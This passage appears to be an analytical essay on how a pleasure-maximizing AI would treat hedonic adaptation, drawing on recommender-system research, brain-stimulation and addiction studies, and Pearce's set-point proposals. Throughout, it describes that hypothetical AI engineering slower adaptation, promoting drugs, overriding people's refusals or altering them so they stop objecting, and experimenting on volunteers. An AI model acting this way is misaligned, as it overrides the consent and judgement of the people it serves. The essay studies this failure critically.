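The AI would gain far more if it could change how fast people adapt. If the adaptation rate a falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the limit rises from 250 to (100 − 50) / 0.02 = 2,500. To reach that limit without slowing adaptation, the AI would have to raise the best possible circumstances from 100 to 550.

| What the AI changes | Most pleasure it can produce for one person |
|---|---|
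| Circumstances only, up to 100 | 250 in total |
| Circumstances only, up to 200 | 750 in total |
| Circumstances up to 100, and expectations every 20 periods | About 247 every 20 periods |
| Circumstances up to 100, with a cut to 0.02 | 2,500 in total |
| Circumstances up to 100, with a cut to 0 | 50 every period |

These gains take time. Over the first ten periods, cutting *a* to 0.02 raises the total only from 223 to 457, because even someone who did not adapt would collect 500 in that time. An AI with a short horizon would have less reason to interfere with adaptation.

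Slower adaptation would also make misfortunes hurt for longer. A fall from 100 to 50 would eventually subtract 2,500 units instead of 250. The AI would therefore prefer people to adapt slowly to good changes and quickly to bad ones. If a were 0.02 for gains and 0.2 for losses, going from 50 to 100 and back would add 2,500 units and subtract 250. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that people may adapt faster to gains than to losses, in which case their ups and downs would produce a net loss.

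Adaptation thus gives a pleasure-maximizing AI a reason to change the process that makes people adapt, because improving their circumstances soon adds little more pleasure. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), a paper on complex systems, contains a similar idea. It proposes that external sources of happiness of size S produce total happiness of S / (1 − n), where n measures how strongly a person or society amplifies them. If n is 0.5, increasing S by 10 percent raises happiness by 10 percent, but increasing n to 0.6 raises it by 25 percent. The paper recommends that policy focus more on n, "our internal state", than on S. It calls this a conjecture and relies on the mistaken claim that paralyzed accident victims return to almost their old level of happiness.

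Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion, though he normally prefers to consider changing environments before changing minds. He worried that better events may feel good partly because people compare them with worse ones. But if a genetic set point prevents any environment from having a lasting effect, he wrote, "Delete it without a qualm." A commenter replied that their low baseline made them create things and that they wanted to keep it.

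An AI forbidden from acting on brains directly would still have an incentive to change them. Through people's circumstances alone, it could fund research on drugs that slow adaptation, make the drugs cheap, and arrange people's lives so that they wanted to take them.

### Would partial adaptation change the answer?

The 250-unit limit assumes that people adapt completely, which the evidence on separation, illness and financial loss contradicts. *Accounting for Adaptation in the Economics of Happiness* (Kimball, Nunn and Silverman) likewise found that many events in the lives of older Americans substantially affected their wellbeing, and that these effects followed very different courses over time. An AI would therefore look for the changes whose effects on wellbeing last longest.

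If adaptation is only partial, the AI has a good reason to improve people's circumstances, but it would still gain from slowing adaptation. Gregory cites an estimate that 60 percent of the happiness from a rise in income eventually disappears. If that were true of every improvement, raising someone from 50 to 100 would permanently add 20 units of pleasure per period, compared with 50 if there were no adaptation. The AI could therefore gain another 30 units per period by stopping adaptation, more than the 20 it would keep by improving circumstances alone.

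Improving people's circumstances would also increase the AI's incentive to stop adaptation. Preventing the loss would be worth 6 units per period for a person raised from 50 to 60, compared with 30 for the person raised to 100.

An AI's strongest reason to keep improving people's circumstances is that some misery doesn't fade. If chronic pain lowers someone's feelings by 10 units in every period, curing it adds more than 250 units after 25 periods. An AI might spend a long time on pain, unemployment and loneliness before it ran out of such problems, and most people would approve.

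But the AI would treat the cause only if that were the most efficient way to improve the feeling. A drug that stopped people from minding unemployment, but left the job market as it was, could score just as well. Once the AI had relieved the misery, it would again have to choose between adding pleasures that fade and changing how they fade.

This model may also leave out some sources of lasting pleasure. *Utility and Happiness*, an economics paper, treats happiness as the sum of short-lived elation at good news and a baseline mood that people can invest in, much as they invest in their health. If that is right, an AI could produce lasting gains by improving whatever supports people's baseline mood, without changing how they adapt to news.

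### Recommender systems that account for adaptation

Recommender systems, which choose videos, songs and ads for people, already involve a small version of this planning problem. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people tired of content quickly. Listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in.

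Curmei and colleagues modeled hedonic adaptation as a steady drift in a user's tastes toward a fixed baseline. Recommendations don't change the drift's speed or destination, so if adaptation is the only effect, the user's tastes end up the same under every recommender. The researchers also modeled mere exposure, which makes people like things more as they see them more often. In simulations that combined the two effects, adaptation limited how far a recommender could move a user's tastes.

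In another simulation, which included mere exposure but not adaptation, they tested a recommender that showed users only items in the direction their tastes had just moved. It scored higher than a standard system on both engagement and the diversity of what people watched, but lower when users' tastes were fixed. Its advantage came from deliberately changing the users, which Curmei and colleagues consider arguably undesirable. The simulation shows how changing people can improve a score that seems harmless, but it did not test whether a system would learn to slow adaptation.

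Later models use adaptation to time and choose content:

- Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, calculate when to show repeated ads. In their model, adaptation helps determine how many ads to show, while the best times depend only on how long the annoyance from earlier ads lasts. If it lasts long, the best schedule groups many ads at the beginning and end.
- *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user has a limit beyond which more novelty stops helping, and that a system can pass this limit for some users while its average scores still look fine.
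- *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) gives each user a moving reference point for unfamiliarity, based on Helson's theory. After a week of familiar sitcoms, a documentary on an unknown subject may be too much, but after a week of exploring new genres it may be just right. The model predicted users' choices less accurately on every dataset when the researchers removed the extra weight on recent experience.

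These systems optimize for ratings, clicks, purchases or continued use rather than felt pleasure, and people can keep watching something they no longer enjoy. But a system that accounts for users' moving reference point could plan ahead to shift it, for example by gradually recommending more unusual content until users want things they would have rejected at first.

### Is adaptation a fault to correct?

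Gregory gives a reason not to treat adaptation as a defect. Emotions can fit their objects or fail to, as fear fits a spreading cancer but not a harmless spider. Happiness seems to fit good circumstances, so it is puzzling that someone could be overjoyed about a new job and indifferent to the same job two years later.

Gregory's solution starts from the observation that circumstances can always get better, but human happiness has an upper limit. If happiness had to be proportional to the best possible circumstances, which have no limit, no one should ever be happy. Choosing a fixed level of goodness that deserves full happiness doesn't work either. If that level is a paradise, almost everyone should be miserable, and if it is the life of a medieval laborer, almost everyone today should be close to ecstatic, whatever happens to them.

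The level therefore has to change with what is realistic for a person. Clean drinking water might warrant 80 percent of full happiness when a person first gets it and 55 percent once it is commonplace. Someone who stayed overjoyed about their wedding forever would have little room left to be happy about anything else.

Gregory's explanation of adaptation resembles Rayo and Becker's, which also begins with a limited range of happiness. Rayo and Becker argue that a moving benchmark helps people choose well, whereas Gregory argues that it lets people respond appropriately to what happens. On either account, a person would lose something if the AI cut their *a* to zero, because they would be near their maximum happiness and good news would hardly affect them.

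A pleasure-maximizing AI would not count that loss, because its goal includes only how good people feel, and Gregory separates whether happiness is fitting from whether it is beneficial. Gregory also allows that the argument may not apply to moods without an object or to bare conscious feeling, which is close to what the AI would be maximizing. The argument does give people a reason to refuse such a change, even if it would make them feel better. But it supports only some adaptation and doesn't specify the right speed, so it doesn't rule out slowing adaptation down.

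## Does pleasure produced directly in the brain fade too?

In Bostrom's story, the AI turns to electrodes because they please its sponsor more reliably than good company or money. If the pleasure from an electrode also faded, the AI would gain little by switching. Researchers have stimulated the brains of animals and people since the 1950s, but they have mostly measured how hard the subjects worked for the stimulation, which may not reflect how good it felt.

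### Rats that kept pressing

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would work to have certain parts of their brains electrically stimulated. Olds soon called these parts "pleasure centers".

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) measured how hard and how long the rats would work for stimulation. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. When the pedal stimulated a rewarding part of the brain, the rat pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times an hour at the most effective sites. Well-fed rats would also cross a floor that shocked their feet to get more stimulation, and they put up with far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

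Rats that had the pedal for an hour a day usually pressed as fast after months as they had at first. With unlimited access, the results depended on the part of the brain:

| Site of the electrode | One hour a day | Unlimited access |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothalamus, deep in the brain | Steady for months | One rat pressed over 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate |
| Septal area, in the forebrain | One rat pressed 1,000 times an hour | The same rat pressed only 1,000 times in 24 hours |

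Olds thought the forebrain rats showed "some genuine satiation", while the hypothalamic rats kept pressing until they were physically exhausted. If pressing measures pleasure, an electrode in the right place gives a pleasure that doesn't fade, which is what Bostrom's AI would need. But in his last publication, in 1977, Olds left open whether these electrodes had produced pleasure at all.

### Wanting without liking

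An animal might press a pedal because the stimulation feels good, or because the stimulation makes it want to press again. To separate wanting from liking, the psychologist Kent Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal would work.

He used facial expressions. Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. As *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains, the experimenter puts the taste directly into the animal's mouth, so the animal can react to it without having wanted it.

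Berridge first used this method to test the role of dopamine, a chemical messenger that most neuroscientists in the 1980s thought produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when they received a sweet solution, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. When they learned to dislike the taste, their facial reactions changed to match. In other experiments, extra dopamine activity made rats pursue food harder without making them like it more.

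Berridge and Elliot Valenstein applied the same test to "pleasure electrodes" in 1991. Stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but they did not seem to enjoy sweet tastes any more than before and, if anything, showed more disgust. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* found that activating dopamine neurons is enough to keep mice pressing a lever. If those neurons produce wanting, months of steady pressing could show that wanting doesn't fade without showing whether pleasure does.

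Studies of people support the same conclusion. Robinson and Berridge report that dopamine-suppressing drugs reduce how much people want rewards but not how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. In one study, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a very low dose of cocaine and one that delivered salt water. They felt nothing from either and insisted that both were placebos, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

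Some evidence conflicts with this account. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) describes studies in which rats on certain dopamine-blocking drugs licked sugar water in shorter bursts, as they do when it is diluted. This suggests they enjoyed it less. Defenders of the facial measure reply that licking is voluntary, so it depends partly on wanting.

Facial reactions are also an indirect measure of felt pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) uses "liking", in quotation marks, for the observable reaction, which Berridge thinks can occur without conscious feeling. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux doubts that science can determine what animals feel. The human ratings therefore matter more for a pleasure-maximizing goal than the rats' facial reactions, even though the two mostly agree.

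Berridge and his colleagues found several "hedonic hotspots", small brain areas where certain chemicals, including opioids but not dopamine, double or triple a rat's liking reactions to sweetness. Those mapped so far are each about a cubic millimeter, and the human equivalents would probably be about a cubic centimeter. The hotspots seem to work only together, since suppressing one prevents another from increasing the pleasure. The circuits for wanting are larger and more robust, which Berridge suggests may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

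A pleasure-maximizing AI would therefore need to act on the hotspots, and an electrode that only made people want more stimulation would fail. The experiments with sugar show that the hotspots can strengthen a pleasure, but not whether the effect would last through years of constant stimulation.

### Patients who could stimulate themselves

The psychiatrist Robert Heath let some of his patients stimulate their own brains. The best known is a depressed man whom Heath called B-19. According to Gizmodo, B-19 activated his electrode 850 times in three hours and didn't want Heath's team to unhook him. Most people took the repeated stimulation as a sign of great pleasure, but Berridge disagreed after reading the records decades later.

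Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* likewise suggests that such electrodes may produce craving without pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach are slightly more cautious in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (2011), where they say the electrodes were unlikely to have produced "much true pleasure". Heath's own data gave some reason to doubt that the patients were seeking pleasure, since the abstract of his 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, notes that they would stimulate themselves rapidly "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response."

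This reading is uncertain, because B-19 did say the stimulation felt good and Berridge had only the records to go on. But people may mistake a strong urge for pleasure, especially when everything around them suddenly seems more attractive. Berridge describes a man who, when his electrode was first turned on, realized he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral. He went the next day. A woman with an electrode in a different area became talkative, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. In both cases the stimulation made the person want new things, whether or not it also gave them pleasure.

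*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) reported a more troubling case, a 48-year-old woman who could control the electrode she had for chronic pain. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, she discovered that the stimulation was also erotic. According to a passage from the case report in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she came to use it all day, neglecting her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to adjust the device. She sometimes begged for limits on her access, then soon demanded it back.

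She also tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. She may have developed tolerance and needed more stimulation for the same pleasure, or her desire may have grown while the pleasure stayed the same or shrank. Nobody recorded how good the stimulation felt over time, so we can't tell which from the report. But during the last two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive, so her case is poor evidence for lasting happiness, even if each press still felt good.

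An AI that judged pleasure by what people choose would have rated her device a great success, because she used it constantly, preferred it to nearly everything else and objected when she lost it. The AI could make the same mistake about products without electrodes, such as chatbots that people come to want more but like less.

The clearest report of intense pleasure comes from a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. As Nautilus recounts, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several strengths of stimulation and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10:

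| Stimulation | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | About 2 | 8 |
| Somewhat stronger | 3 | 6 |
| Much stronger | 10 | None |
| Strongest | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on a moderate level at which he felt roughly normal. The next day he felt fine but asked to be a "little happier" for the next few weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that people should have room for their moods to rise and fall, and that good events should still feel good. The patient eventually stopped coming to his checkups. In 2012, Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins used the case to ask how much happiness is too much.

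This case is harder to explain as wanting alone. The man smiled broadly, said the stimulation was like being high on drugs and rated his happiness at 10, the top of the scale, before he asked for anything. But the ratings come from a single session, so they don't show whether he would still have felt that happy after a month. The strongest stimulation also brought back most of his anxiety.

### Tolerance and a sinking baseline

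Drugs provide much more evidence on repeated use. Tolerance, the weakening of a drug's effect as someone keeps taking it, is especially strong with opioids and alcohol. An AI that used such a drug to keep people happy would have to keep raising the dose.

The neuroscientists George Koob and Michel Le Moal proposed that repeated drug use also lowers a person's mood before each dose. They built on opponent-process theory, in which a pleasure triggers an opposing process that grows stronger with repetition. If the next dose comes before the opposing process has faded, the person starts below their normal mood. Koob and his colleagues attribute the low mood partly to stress chemicals in the brain. They call this process allostasis, meaning that the body settles at a new level instead of returning to the old one.

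Suppose a dose of a drug raises someone's mood by 10 points, and each dose leaves their starting mood 1 point lower than before. The first dose takes them from 0 to 10 and the second from −1 to 9. By the eleventh, they start at −10 and the same 10-point lift only brings them back to 0, so they now need the drug to feel normal. An AI that measured only the lift would detect no change.

Robinson and Berridge dispute that avoiding this low mood is the main cause of addiction. People often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and withdrawal from cocaine can be fairly mild and short. Some people with alcohol use disorder still enjoy drinking and have little withdrawal or distress. One of the stress chemicals in Koob's theory can also make rats pursue rewards without distressing them, and the rats seem to seek out its effects.

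Robinson and Berridge propose that drugs can make the dopamine system more reactive, a change they call incentive sensitization. Cues such as the sight of a syringe then trigger stronger wanting, which can last for months or years after someone stops taking the drug. Liking may stay the same or decline. If dopamine produced pleasure, people with a sensitized dopamine system should enjoy a drug more and be satisfied with less of it, but this isn't what happens in addiction.

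The dispute is mostly about why people keep taking drugs, but what happens to the pleasure matters more for a pleasure-maximizing AI. Neither theory predicts that the pleasure will grow. Repeated use could also make the rest of life feel worse, as Koob and Le Moal argue, and leave the same person pursuing something intensely for little pleasure, as Robinson and Berridge argue.

The AI might try to avoid tolerance by spacing out doses, just as it could rotate songs or desserts to keep people from tiring of them. But in the rat studies that Robinson and Berridge review, alternating binges with breaks sensitized the dopamine system more than continuous access did, and produced more addiction-like behavior. Breaks that preserved some of the pleasure might therefore also make people want the drug more.

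These effects vary widely between people. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, while fewer than 4 percent of those prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. The differences have many causes, including the setting in which people take the drug, but they suggest that an AI could not work out one safe dose from the average response.

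### Treatments for depression that keep working

Deep brain stimulation has had more encouraging results in people with severe depression. Surgeons implant electrodes that continuously stimulate a chosen area of the brain. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano first tried it on a severely depressed patient in 2003. According to Nautilus, she suddenly felt a great calm, like seeing the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The feeling disappeared as soon as the stimulation stopped.

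Other patients had similar moments during surgery, but the lasting improvement came gradually over months and did not feel like euphoria. Mayberg says the treatment takes patients "from minus 10 to 0". One patient went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to tell her that the feeling would not come.

Several long-term studies have found benefits that persist:

| Treatment | Condition | Result |
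|---|---|---|
| Deep brain stimulation | Severe depression | 48% responded in the long term and 35% recovered enough to count as in remission |
| Deep brain stimulation in and near the nucleus accumbens | Severe OCD | After 3 to 21 years, 22 of 30 patients had responded |
| Stimulation of the vagus nerve, alongside usual treatment | Severe depression | Over five years, 67.6% responded, compared with 40.9% on usual treatment alone |

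The first row comes from a 2025 review, *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders*, which estimates that the response rate among patients reached 50 percent after about 21 months. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites a similar result, with half of 275 patients responding in the long term.

The OCD figures come from a 2026 study, *Long-term outcomes of nucleus accumbens/anterior limb of the internal capsule*. Of the 15 patients who had responded after one year, 14 were still responding at their last checkup, and eight others began responding after the first year. The study measured OCD symptoms, not happiness, but it shows that stimulation near the reward system can keep its effect for years.

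This gradual improvement is the opposite of the usual course of hedonic adaptation, and it also differs from tolerance to opioids.

However, it is unclear how much of the improvement in depression comes from the stimulation. In controlled trials, some patients receive sham treatment, with the device in place but not stimulating. In the 2025 review, response rates rose similarly with real and sham treatment. Sponsors halted several trials. As of mid-2025, no regulator had approved deep brain stimulation for depression, though larger trials were under way in the United States and Europe.

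In the same review, a few patients relapsed when their device's battery ran down and improved after doctors replaced it, which is some reason to think that the stimulation matters. If the stimulation was responsible, their brains had not permanently adjusted to a better mood and still depended on the device.

The evidence for vagus nerve stimulation, which acts on a nerve connecting the brain to organs in the body, is also mixed. *A Review of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Disease* (2026) reports both the five-year results in the table and a more recent randomized trial of 493 patients that missed its main goal after 12 months.

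Some newer deep brain stimulation devices are "closed-loop": they monitor brain activity and stimulate only when they detect a pattern linked to the patient's symptoms. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues described one woman with severe depression who improved quickly with such a device and stayed better. One patient can't show how often this would work. The device was also designed to interrupt symptoms of depression, so her case doesn't show whether stimulation could keep someone elated.

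Lifting depression can restore pleasure as well as relieve pain. *Deep brain stimulation improves symptoms across all dimensions in treatment-resistant depression* (Runia, Mol and colleagues, 2025) reviewed patients' records and found that every group of symptoms improved, including anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. Schlaepfer considers anhedonia the central symptom of depression and treats it by stimulating the reward system directly. Mayberg thinks this approach is naive and will produce patients "who demand more and more current". Schlaepfer answers that he has never seen hypomania, an abnormally high and overactive mood, in these patients, and that too much stimulation only makes them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

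If Schlaepfer is right, direct stimulation of the reward system doesn't have to lead to the compulsion that Portenoy's patient developed. But his reply implies that the treatment doesn't take people far above normal, even when doctors set the stimulation too high.

### Holding people far above normal

Under a pleasure-maximizing goal, curing depression is worth the same as making a contented person ecstatic if both improve mood by the same amount for the same length of time. For example, a treatment that raises a depressed person's mood from −10 to 0 adds as much to the total as one that raises a contented person's mood from 0 to +10.

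Researchers have followed hundreds of patients through the first kind of change, although the sham results leave its cause uncertain. For the second kind, the evidence comes from brief sessions like the German patient's, the experience of drug users, and a few cases of compulsive self-stimulation. No study has kept healthy people in intense pleasure for years. Genetic routes to a high mood would work differently, by changing how a brain develops instead of repeatedly pushing a developed brain away from its usual state.

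The success of depression treatments doesn't show what would happen in healthy people. If Mayberg is right, these treatments stop a harmful process, so the brain may not counteract them. Raising a healthy person's mood might instead provoke the opposing process that Koob and Le Moal describe. But it might work in the hotspots for liking, which the early electrodes probably did not target. Nobody has tested this in people for long enough to know.

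Doctors have good reasons not to try using brain stimulation to make healthy people happier. Surgery carries risks, and Nautilus reports that the system costs $20,000, that the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000, and that the batteries need replacing every three to five years. Synofzik and his colleagues saw nothing inherently wrong with using stimulation this way, but they found no good evidence that it would benefit healthy people.

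A pleasure-maximizing AI would have a strong reason to run the long experiment that doctors have not run, because the gain could be enormous if the pleasure lasted. It would also need a way to measure pleasure other than how eagerly its volunteers asked for more.

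## Could an AI raise the set point, or make minds that do not adapt?

Electrodes and drugs push a person's mood away from its usual level, and the brain may counteract the change. An AI might do better to raise the usual level itself, so that people would return to a happier mood after good and bad events. Or it could leave human brains alone and create digital minds that don't get used to pleasure. Philosophers have defended versions of both ideas.

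### Changing the level or the speed

Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay on how people might safely become happy all the time, describes a statistical model that separates the set point from the treadmill, the process of returning to it. Each person has a "home base", a speed of return to it, and some random variation. A simplified version is

m(t+1) = m(t) + k · (s − m(t)) + e(t)

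where m(t) is the person's mood at time t, s is the set point, k is the speed of return (between 0 and 1), and e(t) is the immediate effect of whatever happens.

Suppose someone has a set point of 0 and a k of 0.2. Good news worth 4 points lifts their mood to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56 and so on, for a total of 20 points over time. An AI could change either number:

| Change | Average mood if good and bad news balance | Total effect of good news worth 4 | Total effect of bad news worth −4 |
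|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +20 | −20 |
| k falls to 0.02 | 0 | +200 | −200 |
| s rises to 6 | 6 | +20 | −20 |

Slower adaptation leaves the average unchanged, but a higher set point adds 6 points in every period without changing how people react to news.

People may be able to slow adaptation without changing the set point. In *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, the blogger reductholism describes a psychological model in which improvements keep their effect longer if people continue to appreciate them and vary how they enjoy them.

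### Pearce's proposal

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposed using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. People's moods would still vary along what Pearce calls "gradients" of well-being, but even their worst moments would feel good. People would use better mood-lifting drugs until parents could choose their children's set points.

In 1995, Pearce wrote that genetic engineers would dismantle the treadmill "for ever". In a later passage that appears in Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically engineering humans for enlightenment?* (2014), he would instead keep the treadmill and raise the set point, perhaps by giving people extra copies of genes that promote a cheerful temperament. The later version is safer because dismantling the treadmill means setting k to 0 in the model above, and then nobody would ever recover from bad news.

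Pearce favors changing biology because he thinks no "purely environmental improvement" can permanently move the set point, as quoted in Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*. This claim is too strong, because unemployment and serious illness affect people for a long time. Reductholism also sees a tension in the argument, because the set point has to resist ordinary influences but yield to gene editing. That combination is possible, though, just as a person's eye color doesn't change with diet but would be different with different genes.

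The practical obstacles are larger. Pearce (2026) acknowledges in a new edition of *The Abolitionist Project* that hundreds of genetic variants influence wellbeing, each only slightly, and that nobody can yet edit so many at once in an embryo. Parents using in vitro fertilization could choose among their embryos, but this would have a much smaller effect than editing.

Editing embryos would also do nothing for people already alive. For adults, Pearce points to iproniazid, a drug that doctors gave to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. He reports that many patients became exceptionally happy after a few weeks, although most had not been depressed, and that they did not develop tolerance. But he gives no mood ratings or comparison group, and the patients may have been happier because they were recovering from tuberculosis.

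### Moving between kinds of pleasure

Gómez-Emilsson, of the Qualia Research Institute, wants to keep part of adaptation and put it to use. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria:

- **Fast euphoria** comes from stimulants, exercise or the expectation that something great is about to happen.
- **Slow euphoria** comes from opioids, a massage or hugging someone.
- **Spiritual euphoria** comes from meditation, philosophy or psychedelic drugs.

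Someone who avoided drug tolerance and unpleasant aftereffects could still get stuck on one activity, because euphoria that comes on quickly makes people want to repeat whatever they are doing. People on methamphetamine, for example, sometimes spend tens of hours on one repetitive task.

*Wireheading Done Right* proposes rewiring the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens the brain's response to that kind and makes another easier to feel. In its example, an imaginary couple, Leona and Link, are energetic in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night, and never feel compelled to stay in one state. This resembles rotating songs or desserts, except that engineers would build the rotation into the brain and remove the discomfort of losing each pleasure.

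Nobody has tried this, and engineers would have to remove the unpleasant aftereffects without removing the habituation that keeps people motivated. The essay also claims that electrodes in the nucleus accumbens produce bliss that does not fade, but the records of human patients are too limited to establish this.

The cycle exists partly for economic reasons. Gómez-Emilsson fears that happy but unproductive people would lose out to "pure replicators", minds that care only about surviving and reproducing. An AI that already ran the economy and kept everyone safe would not need people to be productive, so it could keep them in whichever state felt best, provided the feeling lasted.

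### A woman who feels little pain or anxiety

The best-known evidence that someone can live with a very unusual emotional baseline comes from Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher. She has mutations, including one in a stretch of DNA called FAAH-OUT, that impair FAAH, an enzyme that normally breaks down anandamide. Cameron therefore has unusually high levels of anandamide, which the body makes and which acts on the same system as cannabis.

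Gradients, a venture interested in raising set points deliberately, cites two papers on the condition of a woman who scored 0 out of 21 on standard anxiety questionnaires and has never felt depressed or scared (Habib et al., 2019; Mikaeili et al., 2023). It presents her seven decades without developing tolerance as proof that a permanently higher set point is possible.

Her case shows less than this. An anxiety questionnaire can show that someone is not anxious, but not how much pleasure they feel. Researchers first described her in 2019, so the evidence about her earlier decades must come mainly from her own account. Her brain also developed with the mutations from before birth. An adult who took a drug with the same effect might adapt to it.

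Cameron's condition also has drawbacks. Pearce reports that she breaks bones without noticing, although he does not consider her impaired. Someone who doesn't notice a fracture may keep walking on it. Her low anxiety and insensitivity to pain come from the same mutations, so we can't tell from her case whether engineers could produce one without the other.

Still, she taught, raised a family and lived an apparently ordinary life. That is good evidence that people don't need regular anxiety or low mood to function.

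### Cheerful people and manic people

Ordinary differences between people also suggest that higher baselines are possible. Reductholism reports an estimate by the psychologist Robert Cummins that people's set points for wellbeing lie between 71 and 90 on a 100-point scale. Each person's wellbeing normally varies within a band of about 18 to 20 points. If an AI could raise someone's set point from 75 to 90, it would not take them beyond what some people already experience.

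Pearce's main examples are "hyperthymic" people, who are lastingly cheerful and energetic without being manic. In the passage that Genetic Literacy Project reproduces, he says they respond appropriately to events and are often productive and creative. Some are certainly high achievers, but so are some gloomy people. To support Pearce's claim, researchers would need to show that hyperthymic people judge risks and notice mistakes as well as others do. Even if they do, engineers who raised the mood of people who are not naturally cheerful might still harm those people's judgement.

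Mania shows how high mood can go wrong. Pearce describes manic people who hardly sleep, have racing thoughts, spend recklessly and become convinced of their own greatness. Mania can also bring anger and panic instead of euphoria. But when it is euphoric, everything feels right, so the person finds it hard to believe there is a problem.

A pleasure-maximizing AI would need some way to tell mania from hyperthymia, since manic people might rate their mood as highly as hyperthymic people do. It would count the harm from mania only if the harm reduced someone's pleasure. If the AI could pay a manic person's debts and keep them from injury, it might have little reason to end a euphoric episode.

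### Can a blissful mind tell better from worse?

Feelings guide action. Pain makes people pull away from a hot stove, and disappointment makes them reconsider a bad plan. If everything felt equally wonderful, feelings would give a person no reason to choose one thing over another.

Pearce largely accepts this objection to constant bliss. *Can Science Abolish Suffering?* (2013), which appears on his website, states that constant euphoria is incompatible with critical insight and intellectual progress. He answers that people can choose well even if nothing feels bad, as long as better things feel better.

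Suppose a burnt meal feels like −2, an ordinary one like 0 and an excellent one like 3. If engineers add 12 points to every feeling, the meals feel like 10, 12 and 15. The differences are the same, so the person has as much information as before and can make the same choices. Pearce's reply succeeds to this extent.

Raising the set point works less well if pleasure has a fixed ceiling. Suppose feelings used to run from −10 to 10, and engineers can only squeeze them into the range from 6 to 10. The meals now feel like 7.6, 8 and 8.6. If the person can't notice differences smaller than 0.5, the burnt meal feels the same as the ordinary one. Rayo and Becker's hunter-gatherer had the same problem. Engineers would have to raise the ceiling or help people notice smaller differences.

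Injuries are harder to handle than meals because a warning has to be urgent. Pearce suggests rewiring the nerves that detect damage so that they connect to brain cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbors. A child would then learn to avoid injury because it felt less good. Some of Cameron's injuries went unnoticed, so she did not receive the same information in a more pleasant form. Her life therefore supports the possibility of a high baseline more than it supports Pearce's reply about information.

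It is also unclear whether an urgent drop in pleasure could still feel good. Suppose someone's pleasure is normally at 20, and touching a hot stove lowers it to 12. If the drop makes them snatch their hand away as quickly as pain does, they might experience it as pain, even though we give it a positive number. Pearce concedes such minds would have a functional equivalent of unpleasant feelings, but thinks even these might feel more wonderful than anything people can feel today.

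The research on wanting and liking gives his view some support but does not show that a strong drive to escape can occur without any unpleasant feeling. If feelings depend partly on expectations, someone used to 20 might also come to find 12 miserable.

Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, describes another possible failure, where a genetic change increases liking but eliminates wanting. A person might then feel content all day without wanting to do anything. He considers this a form of wireheading and wants to preserve people's motivation.

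A pleasure-maximizing AI might not share that aim. If pleasure has a ceiling of 10 and a person's feelings range from 6 to 10, their average might be 8. Holding them at 10 would raise that average by 2 points. They could no longer judge their situation by how it felt, but an AI that made all their decisions would not need them to. Pearce himself wrote in 1995 that people's inability to look after themselves would not be a particular problem if robots served them. The AI would therefore keep the gradients only while people's own choices helped produce more pleasure.

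### Consent and going back

Pearce doubts that anyone would be forced to accept happiness. He imagines people choosing it, and worries more about governments that might forbid it. A pleasure-maximizing AI, by contrast, would respect someone's refusal only if overriding it would reduce total pleasure, for instance by frightening other people. It could also change the person so that they no longer objected.

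Parents would have to decide for children who did not yet exist. Pearce replies that parents already choose a child's first language and upbringing without consent, and that the same objection would rule out correcting inherited diseases. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody may ever make such choices for a child. But a child can learn another language later, whereas an edit to an embryo may be impossible to undo and can pass to later generations. If an edit caused harm that appeared only in middle age, millions of people might already have it by then.

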